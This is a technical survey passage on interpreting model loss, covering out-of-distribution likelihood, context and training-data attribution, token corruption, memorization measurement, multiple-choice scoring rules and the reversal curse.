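Information about what an image shows makes up a tiny part of its total loss. A label for one of 1,000 equally likely classes carries ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information. Knowing the label can therefore lower a perfect predictor's total loss by at most 6.9 nats on average, about 0.1% of the estimated 6,800 nats of entropy in a 32 × 32 image.

Henighan and colleagues found something similar when they measured how much a caption lowered a model's loss on the image that followed. For models with a billion parameters, the caption lowered the loss by about 8 nats on average, out of around 6,600 for the whole image according to their fitted curve. A better model would extract more from the caption, and many captions in the data had little to do with the image.

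An image model can keep improving in important ways after its loss curve looks flat. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their 32 × 32 pixel models to classify ImageNet photographs. Above about 10 million parameters, the models' generative loss was approaching its estimated minimum, but classification error kept falling as a power law in model size. They concluded that much of the important semantic information lies in the "last few bits".

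The last small reductions in per-token loss still add up to a lot of information per image. On the fitted curve, increasing model size from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the mean loss from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per token, or about 2%. Over 3,072 tokens, that is nearly 170 nats, about 24 times the information needed to identify the image's class.

The 170 nats could still consist largely of better predictions of texture, with a few nats from improved object knowledge. Henighan and colleagues also mention that pretraining may simply help large models avoid overfitting when they learn to classify. Models of the same design trained only on classification did overfit.

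Some of the loss on patch codes comes from differences between codes that nobody could see in the picture. Sudakov and colleagues added noise to the feature vectors before the quantizer assigned codes. With the larger codebook, this changed 27% of the codes but barely affected reconstruction quality. Every wrong guess between such near-equivalent codes still adds to a model's loss. Adding this noise during training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 0.769 to 0.780.

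Li and colleagues found signs that learning fine detail can compete with learning content. In one version of their method, the model reconstructed each patch from the earlier patches and a noisy copy of that patch. A copy with little noise lacked only fine detail. Classification was best when training concentrated on very noisy copies, and it got worse quickly as the share of cleaner copies grew.

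### Low loss on unfamiliar images

An image model can have a lower loss on images unlike its training data than on new images similar to it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Its loss was about 3.5 bits per colour value on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.4 on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Glow is not autoregressive, but like autoregressive models it gives exact probabilities. The researchers saw the same effect in PixelCNN, which is autoregressive.

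This is possible because loss is the sum of entropy and divergence. On unfamiliar images, the divergence may be large because the model has learned the wrong distribution. But if the images are simple enough, their entropy is so low that the sum is still below the loss on familiar images. Images of house numbers are mostly smooth areas of similar colour. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to this lower variation in pixel values, and showed that reducing an image's contrast also lowers its loss. A model trained on house numbers had a higher loss on CIFAR-10 than on house numbers.

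In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tested the role of simplicity by compressing the images with ordinary formats such as PNG. Images that compressed to smaller files tended to have lower losses. Subtracting the compressed size from the loss made unfamiliar images much easier to detect.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes low loss on unfamiliar images to their backgrounds. The researchers trained an autoregressive model on small pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, which have more empty black pixels. When they compared a random digit with a random clothing picture, the digit had the higher loss only 9% of the time. They then trained a second model on clothing pictures with randomly altered pixels, so that it learned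 mainly the background, and subtracted its loss from the first model's. The digit had the higher result 99% of the time. As in the classifier of Sudakov and colleagues, subtracting two losses on the same image removes most of what is unrelated to its content.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flow models like Glow mainly learn relationships between nearby pixels that hold in almost any photograph. When they trained the models on features from an image-recognition network instead of on pixels, the models detected out-of-distribution images better. The finding does not transfer directly to autoregressive models, which have a different internal structure, but they too can achieve most of their reduction in loss by learning how neighbouring pixels or patches relate.

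## Attributing a loss to context, tokens and training data

A low loss on the last word of "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" results from both the rest of the sentence and the training documents from which the model learned the city's name. The sentence could also be used as training data, so we can ask what a model learns from each of its words. Researchers study these effects by varying the context, corrupting training tokens, and estimating the effect of whole training documents.

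### Crediting the tokens in the context

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, introduced a way to trace a prediction back through its context:

1. Pick a target token, show the model only the token just before it, and record the loss on the target.
2. Extend the context by one token to the left and record the loss again.
3. Credit the change in loss to the token just added.
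4. Repeat until the context reaches its full length, which was 1,023 tokens in their experiments.

The credit for the token $k$ places back is the model's estimate of $I_k$, the information that this token adds once all the tokens after it are known. The method needs only the model's output probabilities. A sliding window with a stride of 1 gives each token's loss at every context length.

Here is an invented example with the headline "Mongolia: Gobi dust reaches Ulaanbaatar", treating each word as one token and ignoring the colon:

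| Visible context | Loss on "Ulaanbaatar" (nats) | Fall | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | – | – |
| reaches | 9.0 | 3.0 | reaches |
| dust reaches | 8.5 | 0.5 | dust |
| Gobi dust reaches | 4.0 | 4.5 | Gobi |
| Mongolia: Gobi dust reaches | 3.5 | 0.5 | Mongolia |

"Gobi" gets nine times as much credit as "Mongolia", but only because it is closer to the target. Both words point to the same country, so whichever comes second adds little. Suppose that the loss with "Mongolia: dust reaches" as context is 3.8 nats. If "Mongolia" is added before "Gobi", it gets 4.7 nats of credit and "Gobi" gets 0.3. The two words together lower the loss by 5.0 nats in either order, as the chain rule requires:

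$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;a,b) = \mathrm{PMI}(x;b) + \mathrm{PMI}(x;a \mid b) = \mathrm{PMI}(x;a) + \mathrm{PMI}(x;b \mid a)$$

The opposite happens when two tokens are informative only in combination. In the string 3 × 4 = 12, one of the set of 81, the digit C = 1 has a loss of 1.56 nats without context. Adding B = 4 to the context lowers the loss only to 1.50, because two of the nine possible products (12 and 16) begin with 1. Adding A = 3 then lowers it to 0, so A gets almost all the credit. If A is added first, A gets 0.46 nats and B gets 1.10.

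Cífka and Liutkus therefore warn that a high score means a token is important given the context that follows it, not in isolation. The Shapley value from game theory averages the credit over all possible orders, so it would split it evenly between tokens with the same information. But computing it requires a loss for every subset of the context, which is 1,024 losses for ten tokens and over a million for twenty. Most of these subsets have gaps in the middle, and an ordinary left-to-right model has not trained on such text.

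For their own importance scores, Cífka and Liutkus replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's full-context prediction and its prediction from the shorter context. The divergence compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, while the loss depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. When the full-context prediction is wrong, a misleading token that moves the model toward it gets a positive score under the divergence but a negative score under the loss.

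In a test of three models with up to 6 billion parameters on eight English documents, the loss for most kinds of word levelled off at 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but their loss kept falling as the context grew, and from 162 tokens onward it was lower than the loss on common nouns. Eight documents are a small sample, but the result makes sense because a name that has already appeared in a document is likely to appear again.

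Methods that examine the model's internals can give very different results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) used the model's gradients to measure how much each input position contributes to a prediction at each layer. Recent positions received more weight in deeper layers, and in the final layer the last token received nearly all of it. Scrambling the words hardly changed how the weight was distributed across positions (correlations above 0.99).

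The models may still have used earlier words. A transformer predicts from the last position's activations, so useful information from earlier words has to reach that position by the final layer. The profiles show where information is located inside the model, and they would look much the same whether or not the headline mentioned Mongolia.

### What a model learns from a training token

During training, a model learns to predict each token and also learns to use it as context for later ones. The token's own loss measures only the first of these. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated the two roles in September 2026 by replacing about 10% of the training tokens with wrong ones and controlling where the errors appeared:

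| Condition | Context the model reads | Tokens it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | Original |
| Targets only | Original | Corrupted |
| Context only | Corrupted | Original |
| Both | Corrupted | Corrupted |

Suppose the error changes "Mongolia" to "Peru" in "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar". With errors in the targets only, the model learns to predict "Peru" after "The capital of", but the context for the rest of the sentence still contains "Mongolia". With errors in the context only, it learns to predict "Mongolia", but is then trained to predict "Ulaanbaatar" after "The capital of Peru is".

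The researchers compared two kinds of error. Random replacements came from anywhere in the vocabulary. Predictable replacements were complete words that a small language model ranked between 10th and 50th as continuations of the preceding text. At 128 positions, a clean GPT-2-large model had a mean loss of 17.4 nats on the random replacements, 6.6 on the predictable ones and 4.0 on the original tokens.

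They then trained GPT-2-large from scratch on 9 billion tokens under each condition and measured damage as the increase in loss on clean held-out text over a model trained on clean data. When the errors were in both the targets and the context, predictable and random replacements did similar damage despite their very different losses. Predictable replacements did less damage than random ones when the errors were only in the targets, and more when the errors were only in the context.

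The model trained on corrupted context did worse than the one trained on corrupted targets in 95.1% of 19,531 held-out passages when the replacements were predictable, but better in 99.6% when they were random.

Yuan and colleagues found the same reversal in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and in Qwen3 models that had already completed their original training. Predictable errors did 0.06 to 0.09 nats less damage than random errors when they were targets, and 0.04 to 0.07 nats more when they were context. When only 3% of tokens were corrupted, the differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.01 nats but kept the same direction. They repeated two of the settings with three random seeds, and the reversal appeared every time.

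To explain this, the researchers varied how well each wrong token fitted the text before it and the text after it. When the wrong token was a target, a better fit with the preceding text reduced the damage, whatever text followed. When it was context, a better fit with the preceding text helped slightly if the token also fitted the following text, but did harm if it didn't.

A plausible reason is that a model can learn to disregard an obvious error. In "The capital of gasket is Ulaanbaatar", the word "gasket" clearly does not belong, but "The capital of Peru is Ulaanbaatar" looks like an ordinary sentence, so the model learns a false association from it.

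Text written by language models has a similar property, because the model chooses each token to fit what precedes it. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-2-medium replace 32-token stretches of human text, after which the original text resumed. When the model always chose its most probable token, the mean loss on its text was 1.2 nats, but the loss on the next human token rose by 9.6 nats. Random tokens had a mean loss of 13.6 nats but raised the loss on the next human token by 6.4 nats.

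In training, generated stretches again did less damage than random tokens when used as targets, but more when used as context. With both roles combined, they did less damage, at 0.018 nats for text made by always choosing the most probable token and 0.025 for random tokens in the matching experiment. The test is also harsher than most uses of synthetic text, because a document written entirely by a model never switches back to human text.

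### Selecting and reweighting tokens by loss

Several training methods use losses to decide which tokens to emphasise. As *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* explains, Rho-1 subtracts a reference model's loss on each token from the current model's loss, and trains only on the tokens with the largest differences. A large difference means that the reference model predicts the token well, so it is learnable, but the current model has not learned it yet. MiLe gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain, which risks favouring tokens that no model could predict.

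*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* bases its weights on the difference between a token's losses with short and long context, the same comparison that LongPPL uses for evaluation. In one example, from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the character Melquíades reappears after 10,000 tokens. The loss on "Mel" is 4.84 nats with the short context and 3.76 with the long one, so this token gets a high weight. The word "one" in the same passage gets a low weight because its loss is about 4.5 nats with both contexts.

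The method brought modest gains when the researchers extended Llama-3 8B's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Training on only the highest-scoring tokens, with the original model computing the short-context losses, raised the score on the long-context benchmark LongBench from 44.4 to 45.1 and on RULER from 89.9 to 90.4. Computing both losses with the model being trained raised the LongBench score further, to 46.5, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.4 to 60.2.

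All these methods change how strongly the model learns to predict a token but leave the token in the context. Yuan and colleagues tested the consequences for errors by giving the training program the exact positions of the predictable replacements. One remedy dropped the loss at those positions. The other kept every loss but added a learned flag to the input that marked the corrupted tokens as unreliable when the model read them.

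| Remedy | Damage recovered, GPT-2 | Damage recovered, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the losses on corrupted tokens | −13% | −0.3% |
| Flag corrupted tokens in the input | 39% | 41% |

Dropping the losses did not help, and on GPT-2 it made the results slightly worse, perhaps because a model still learns something about the language from words that are wrong but plausible. The flag undid about 40% of the damage. Flags at random positions undid none of it (−1%), so the benefit came from knowing which tokens were wrong.

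So even if Rho-1 rejected every plausible error in a training set, it might do little to reduce the harm, because the model would still have those errors in its context. To find tokens that do harm as context, a selection method would also have to use the losses on later tokens. For example, it could measure how much a token raises the mean loss on the next 16 tokens, as Yuan and colleagues did to measure the fit with the following text.

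Selecting tokens by loss may still be useful despite this result. Most tokens that these methods reject are correct but too easy or too unpredictable to be worth learning, and the experiment did not test those. It also tested the remedies only on predictable errors. Dropping losses might work better on random errors, which do most of their damage as targets. In practice nobody has a perfect list of the errors in a training set, so a real flag would probably recover less than 40%.

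### Tracing a prediction to training documents

Removing a document from the training data and training the model again would show how much that document contributed to a prediction, but doing this for every document is impossible. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a training sequence $z$, they calculate

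$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -\nabla f^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of a chosen completion after a prompt, and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the sum of the per-token losses on the training sequence. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which training on $z$ moves the model's parameters.
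- $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ adjusts that movement. The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its parameters, so its inverse shrinks movement in sensitive directions. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.
- $\nabla f$ converts the adjusted movement into a change in the log-probability of the completion.

A positive result means extra training on $z$ would make the completion more likely. $G$ is far too large to compute for a language model, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it and considered only some of each model's parameters, leaving out the attention layers.

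Since $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is a sum over tokens, the influence can also be divided among them, though imperfectly, because the gradient at one position depends on earlier tokens through the activations and on later tokens through their losses. Grosse and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of erasing a token either as an output, by dropping its loss, or as an input, by setting its representation to zero. The two erasures correspond to the target and context roles in the corruption experiment. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calculates influence between individual tokens and tracks how it changes during training.

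### Reversing the order of key phrases

A training sequence's influence depends strongly on word order. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training sequences that most increased the probability of "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". The top sequences consistently mentioned the first president before naming Washington.

To test this, the researchers wrote sentences about a fictional country and measured the influence each would have on the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the description. The influence fell sharply when the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia". It did not fall further when they deleted the description from the reversed sentence, so the remaining influence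 came only from the name. A test with a made-up substance, "gleem", gave the same result.

The way an autoregressive model divides the loss helps explain this. In the reversed sentence, the model predicts the name before it sees the description. Training on the sentence teaches the model that the name occurs and that the description can follow it, but no term in the loss rewards predicting the name from the description.

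The same thing happened with translation. For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin translation of an English passage, one training sequence with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. When the researchers put each Mandarin sentence first, the influence fell to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. That is about a fourfold reduction, smaller than the reduction of at least tenfold that they describe as usual.

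Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer represents what it has read in its lower layers and forms its predictions in its upper layers. Training on the name as context would then change different parameters from training on it as a target. They also caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so a full training run might teach a model to generalize across word orders in ways the method cannot detect.

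Experiments that train models support the role of order. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) points out that the effect resembles the reversal curse, a failure to recall facts in the opposite order from training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal, and it ruled out a failure to understand inverse relations as the cause. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models learned to answer in reverse only if training made them predict the entity that the usual order supplies as context. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, which fits the mechanism that Grosse and colleagues proposed.

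### How far to trust influence scores

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without that sentence.

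Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked the scores against retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact like Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and removed every sentence with that property from the training data. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, to confirm that the model had learned the property from them. They then tested whether three kinds of influence function could identify the removed sentences. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

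On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the property. An influential sentence may share some other feature with the prediction, such as its subject or phrasing. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which BM25, a standard keyword search, was better than an influence method at finding sentences that state a given fact.

These results are also relevant to the phrase-order findings. It would be risky to conclude from a high score that one document taught the model who Zorald Pfaff was. Comparing two versions of the same sentence is safer because only the word order differs.

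### Why prefix length changes measured memorization

Influence functions find clear cases of copying. When Grosse and colleagues tested six famous passages, the most influential training sequences always contained the exact text. A simpler test of memorization gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it can produce the rest, though the result depends on how much of the passage the model is given.

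Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the model, given the preceding $k$ tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduces it word for word. A 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the 50-token passages they tested when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. The sample deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the training data, so these percentages don't apply to the training set as a whole.

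The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so it had not memorized more text. A longer prefix makes it clearer which text to continue. Suppose four training documents share the same opening sentence and then diverge, and the model has memorized all four. Given only the opening, it can do no better than assign each continuation a probability of 25%, which gives a loss of 1.39 nats where they diverge. It will reproduce at most one of the four. With a few more tokens from one document in the prefix, the loss on the next tokens can fall to almost zero, and that document becomes extractable.

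A longer prefix also makes text easier to predict, even if the model has never seen that text. To check how much this mattered, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to a GPT-2 model trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. Most of the second model's completions therefore reflected memorization.

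Extra text before the prefix matters less as the prefix grows. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed related or unrelated documents in front of prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. They counted a 32-token continuation as extractable if its total loss was below 16 nats, a lenient threshold equivalent to a probability of about one in nine million. Longer prefixes lowered the loss and made the set of extractable passages more stable. The extra documents mainly affected passages close to the threshold, and moved more passages out of the extractable set than into it.

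In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, however, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found that short prefixes triggered the most copying when they came from the very beginning of a training sequence. In the smaller models, longer prefixes reduced copying. The models were trained on web text mixed with books, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. Given the first 50 tokens of a sequence, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the passages it had seen 128 times.

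Recall dropped sharply when the prefix started even 64 or 128 tokens further into the sequence. Longer prefixes reduced this drop but never eliminated it. Xu and colleagues conclude that models use the first tokens in the window as an anchor for retrieving memorized text. A test that takes its prefixes only from the middle of training sequences could therefore miss much of what a model has memorized.

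A longer prefix also helps only up to a point. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the share of a book that could be extracted rose with prefix length and then levelled off, since a model does not memorize all of its training data. For a book outside the training data, the share was 0% at every prefix length.

Even a very low loss on a continuation may not mean that the model memorized the passage. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a continuation $s$ after its own prefix $p$ with its average probability after 5,000 random prefixes:

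$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} = e^{\mathrm{PMI}(s;p)}$$

A small ratio means that the continuation is common and would be fairly likely after many other prefixes. "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of only 2.9 in its passage, while "South Atlantic Sea Zone", from what looks like a data file, had a ratio of 4,052. In the largest models tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that counted as memorized under the usual definition failed this stricter test. With longer prefixes, more passages counted as memorized under both definitions, but prefix length made less difference when the continuation was a short name, because many names are common enough for a model to produce without a special prompt.

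A high ratio still doesn't show whether the model memorized a passage or knows a fact. "The capital of Mongolia is" makes "Ulaanbaatar" thousands of times more likely than a random prefix does, even if the model learned the answer from other text. Retraining the model without the passage would show which it was. Tiwari and colleagues did this for 50 passages with a small model, and the logarithm of their ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of removing the passage.

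## Inferring capability from loss

A model's score on a multiple-choice test often comes from comparing its losses on the answer options, much as the image classifiers described earlier picked the label with the lowest total loss. The score depends on both what the model can do and how the evaluator turns token losses into a choice.

### Scoring multiple-choice tests

The evaluator gives the model a question $x$ and sums its losses on the tokens of each answer option $a$. The option with the lowest total loss, and so the highest log-probability $\ln q(a \mid x)$, counts as the model's answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes three versions of this test. In the first, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. In the second, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the evaluator scores only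 the letters. In the third, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the evaluator scores their full text.

Letters are all the same length, but full answers are not. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, which favours short options. Two common corrections are

$$s_{\text{char}} = \frac{\ln q(a \mid x)}{\text{characters in } a} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{PMI}} = \ln q(a \mid x) - \ln q(a \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

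The neutral prompt might be just the word "Answer:", so the second score measures how much the question raised the option's probability. Here is an invented example for the question "What instrument measures air pressure?", with losses in nats:

| Option | Total loss | Loss per character | Loss after neutral prompt | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ruler | **6.0** | 0.86 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| an aneroid barometer | 7.0 | 0.35 | 19.0 | **12.0** |
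| a global positioning system | 8.0 | **0.30** | 12.0 | 4.0 |

Each rule picks a different option. The total favours the ruler because that option is short. Dividing by length favours the positioning system because the end of that phrase is easy to predict from its beginning, and only PMI picks the barometer.

The right answer has a high loss partly because most of its probability goes to a different wording, "a barometer", which is not among the options. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this competition with the question "Who barks?" and the options "dog" and "cat". If a model gives "dog" 30%, "puppy" 30% and "cat" 40%, it picks "cat", although 60% of its probability is on words for a dog.

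Evaluators do not agree on one scoring rule. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by the number of characters on HellaSwag, MMLU and several other tests, and uses PMI on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. The choice matters because different rules often pick different answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules picked the same option only about 60% of the time.

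Dividing by length can also fail to correct for length. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that log-probability on HellaSwag still correlated with answer length after division by the number of bytes. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, dividing by length unexpectedly lowered most models' scores on questions whose options differed slightly in length.

### Later tokens look better

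The average log-probability of a token also depends on how far into an answer it comes. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, had Qwen-2.5-3B write 100 answers to each of 1,500 mathematics and reasoning problems. After position 20, the mean log-probability rose by about 0.15 per 10 tokens. It also rose within sentences, by about 0.08 for every 5 tokens after the last punctuation mark. The opening tokens also had high probabilities, because many answers start with stock phrases such as "To solve this problem".

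Suppose that the log-probability averages −1.0 over the first 20 tokens and then rises at the measured rate. A 40-token answer has a total of about −37 and a mean of −0.92, while a 60-token answer has a total of about −48 and a mean of −0.80. The total favours the shorter answer and the mean favours the longer one, whichever is correct. (The trend cannot continue for long, since a log-probability cannot exceed 0.)

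*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found the same upward trend and the same advantage for longer responses. Some of the rise may come from a change in the mix of responses, because only long responses have late tokens.

A high probability was also a poor sign of a correct answer. Shi and colleagues classified answers as correct if their log-probability exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold to −2.5 made the classification much more accurate, but raising it above −1 made it less accurate because it rejected many correct answers. Giving later tokens less weight helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 61.0% to 61.9% in their system for choosing among ten answers.

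### Apple's forward and backward models

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, tested whether a model that reads backward could do better on multiple-choice questions. They used the three pairs of models described earlier, with 2 or 8 billion parameters. Although the backward models' training loss was 2.1% to 2.4% higher, they scored higher than the forward models on 4 of the 11 tests. These are the accuracies in percent:

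| Test | 2B, DCLM: forward | backward | 2B, FineWeb-Edu: forward | backward | 8B, FineWeb-Edu: forward | backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 19.8 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| OpenbookQA | 36.0 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| LogiQA | 30.6 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| MMLU | 31.7 | 31.3 | 34.6 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 37.1 |
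| Social IQA | 41.6 | 40.9 | 42.8 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 43.5 |
| MathQA | 26.5 | 22.2 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 28.8 | 25.3 |
| Winogrande | 61.0 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| ARC | 54.1 | 43.9 | 60.7 | 52.3 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| PIQA | 74.4 | 58.1 | 74.5 | 57.1 | 77.8 | 59.1 |
| HellaSwag | 60.9 | 45.9 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 71.6 | 49.2 |

(For the smaller FineWeb-Edu model on HellaSwag, the paper's main table gives 42.2 for the backward score, but the percentage change beside it and a second table both fit 44.3.)

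The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where the backward model trained on DCLM scored 10 points higher, a relative improvement of 51%. The largest drop was on HellaSwag, where the 8-billion-parameter backward model scored 22 points lower. Some of the gains are small compared with the sampling error. OpenbookQA has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points, but the gain appeared in all three pairs.

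The two directions used different scoring rules, so the table does not isolate the effect of direction. For the forward models, Zhang and colleagues divided the log-probability of the answer by its length. A backward model reads the answer first and then predicts the question, so they turned to Bayes' rule:

$$\ln p(a \mid x) = \ln p(x \mid a) + \ln p(a) - \ln p(x)$$

The last term is the same for every option. The researchers tried three scores:

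1. $\ln p(x \mid a) + \ln p(a)$, divided by the combined length of question and answer
2. the same sum without the division
3. $\ln p(x \mid a)$ alone, which treats all the options as equally likely beforehand

They used the third for the main results because it did best on most tests. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows that it is PMI scoring in another form:

$$\ln p(x \mid a) - \ln p(x) = \ln p(a \mid x) - \ln p(a)$$

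A perfect forward model with PMI scoring would therefore choose the same options as a perfect backward model with the third rule. In the barking example, Zhang and colleagues assume that, without the question, "dog" has a probability of 0.2 and "cat" 0.6. The question multiplies the probability of "dog" by 1.5 and "cat" by 0.67, so PMI picks "dog" even with a forward model. *Dual-objective Language Models* uses PMI on two of the four tests that the backward models won, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA.

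The scores of the smaller FineWeb-Edu pair show how much the rule matters:

| Test | Forward | Backward, rule 1 | Backward, rule 2 | Backward, rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.4 | 28.8 |
| OpenbookQA | 42.4 | 37.0 | 24.6 | 44.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.9 | 41.9 | 27.2 | 45.1 |
| LogiQA | 28.0 | 31.5 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| PIQA | 74.5 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 57.1 |
| HellaSwag | 60.6 | 33.7 | 43.4 | 44.3 |
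| Mean of all 11 tests | 45.3 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 41.8 |

With the first rule, the backward model keeps its advantage on LogiQA but loses it on the other three tests. On PIQA, the same rule cuts its deficit from 17 points to 4. The deficit on HellaSwag is large under every rule. Zhang and colleagues chose the backward model's rule based on its results on these tests, while the forward models had only one rule. Scoring the forward models with PMI would have made the comparison fairer, but the paper does not do this.

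### Does conditional entropy explain the winners?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the better direction, question to answer or answer to question, is the one with the lower conditional entropy, meaning less uncertainty about the second part once the first is known. To estimate this entropy, they had each model write a 10-token continuation for every test item and recorded the model's loss on its own text. The direction with the lower estimate usually had the higher accuracy, but CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA were exceptions.

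Those exceptions are half of the backward models' wins. The backward estimates were generally higher, so the hypothesis mostly predicts that forward models win, as they did on seven tests. Only TruthfulQA and LogiQA provide evidence that it can also predict a backward win. The estimate also measures the model's confidence in its own text, so an overconfident model would appear to have low entropy.

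The researchers knew the true entropy of the multiplication problems described earlier. The numbers had up to four digits, and the product came either last or first. Each test question had one correct option and three that differed from it by one digit.

| Text order | Model and prediction it scored | True entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product last | Forward: product from both factors | 0 | 99.8% |
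| Product last | Backward: both factors from product | 1.49 | 59.7% |
| Product last | Backward: one factor from product and other factor | 0 | 60.9% |
| Product first | Backward: product from both factors | 0 | 100% |
| Product first | Forward: both factors from product | 1.49 | 97.8% |
| Product first | Forward: one factor from product and other factor | 0 | 99.9% |

In both text orders, the model that predicted the product did best, which fits the hypothesis. But the other rows fit it poorly. With the product last, reducing the entropy from 1.49 to 0 raised the backward model's accuracy by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error. And at an entropy of 1.49, accuracy was 59.7% in one text order and 97.8% in the other.

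Accuracy at dividing a product by one of its factors was 60.9% in one text order and 99.9% in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the computation also matters, but that doesn't explain this difference either, because the calculation is the same in both orders.

The wrong options are a better explanation. With the product last, these options contain altered products, about three quarters of which cannot be written as a product of two numbers in the allowed range. For those, the backward model had to predict a factor from a product it had never seen in training. Given an altered product and one factor, it still produced the original other factor 30.2% of the time. A good model could reject an impossible product by giving it a probability $p(a)$ close to zero, but the third scoring rule leaves that term out.

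### The reversal curse

Because of the reversal curse, a model might be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk) but not the band that played its first gig there.

A model can have a low loss on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and still fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, because that loss does not include a prediction of "Oasis" from "Boardwalk".

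In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact in its original context, such as a club's name after the paragraph leading up to it. They then asked direct questions, whose answer comes second in the source text, and reverse questions, whose answer comes first. Of the facts that GPT-5 could supply in context, it recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions when it answered without reasoning first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

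The disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced the gap on open questions from 9 points to 2.

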